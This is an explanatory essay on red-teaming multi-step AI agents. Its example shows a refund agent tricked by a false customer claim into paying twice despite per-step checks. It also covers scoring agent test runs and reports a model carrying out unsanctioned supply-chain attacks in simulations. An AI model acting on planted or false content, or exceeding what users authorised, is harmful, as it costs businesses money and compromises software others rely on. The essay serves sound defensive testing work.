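In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, included cascading failures in its list of ten major risks for agents. Henderson and Nagpal's draft of that entry, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, describes a single error that spreads from one agent to another and causes harm across the system. The error might be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a compromised memory. The published definition, quoted in Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, is almost the same. Both versions concern errors that pass between agents, but a harmful cascade can also occur within one agent's run.

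Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds, and software checks each step separately. A customer falsely claims that an £80 refund for a returned lamp never arrived.

| Step | What the agent does | Check on this step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's message | May the agent read it? | Pass |
| 2 | Writes "refund not received" in its notes | Does the note match the message? | Pass |
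| 3 | Opens the order, which shows that the lamp was paid for and returned | Is this the right order? | Pass |
| 4 | Sends £80 to the customer's card | Is the amount under £100, and is the card the one on the order? | Pass |
| 5 | Reports that it has sent the refund | Does the report match the payment? | Pass |

The first refund had arrived, so the customer now has £160 for an £80 lamp. The order page doesn't show earlier refunds, and the agent never opened the payment records that do. A content classifier would not flag the message, which contains no hidden instruction and looks like an ordinary complaint. The agent read the false claim at step 1, treated it as true at step 2 and acted on it at step 4. The harm lasts if the shop can't recover the money.

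A check across the whole history would have stopped the second payment:

total refunds for an order ≤ amount paid for that order

Here the refunds would have totalled £160 against a payment of £80. The check has to include refunds from earlier runs, because the first one may have been issued weeks before.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested commercial coding agents on a related task, comparing refunds with orders, payments and returns. In the paper's example, the planted content reached a consequential action three steps after entering the run, and the agent still completed the rest of its work. Knowing that a run contained an attack did not show at which step a monitor would have had enough evidence to intervene.

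The red team should also test a case where the customer's refund really did go missing, because a defence that blocks any second refund would stop all the fraud but leave that customer unpaid. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a genuine one for this reason. A warning about false notices cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

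### Two test plans

| | Single judgement | Multi-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of test | One input and its label | A whole run from a fixed starting state, plus later sessions if the agent has a memory |
| Search space | Changes to one input within a set limit, or a large pool of natural inputs | What to plant, where and when, for each task |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out | Let each run finish, and stop when the budget of attempts runs out |
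| Score | Share of inputs for which the search found a wrong label | Separate rates for content read, believed and acted on, and for lasting harm, alongside success on genuine tasks |
| Typical blind spot | What a later system does with the wrong label | Harm that the tester did not think to look for |

Searching for failures takes many more model calls in an agent than in a classifier. With 10,000 calls, a tester can try 10,000 inputs on a classifier but only 200 runs of a 50-step agent. If 1% of attempts succeed, the tester will find about 100 failures in the classifier but only about two in the agent, with a 13% chance of finding none. Finding no failures in 200 runs is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, especially since a 50-step run with four places to plant text at each step has 200 possible positions for a single piece of text.

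Tests built around an attacker's goal can also miss harm that no attacker requested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks compromise software that other people rely on. A test that checked only whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction would not have counted them. To find these cases, testers have to compare everything the agent changed with what the user authorised.
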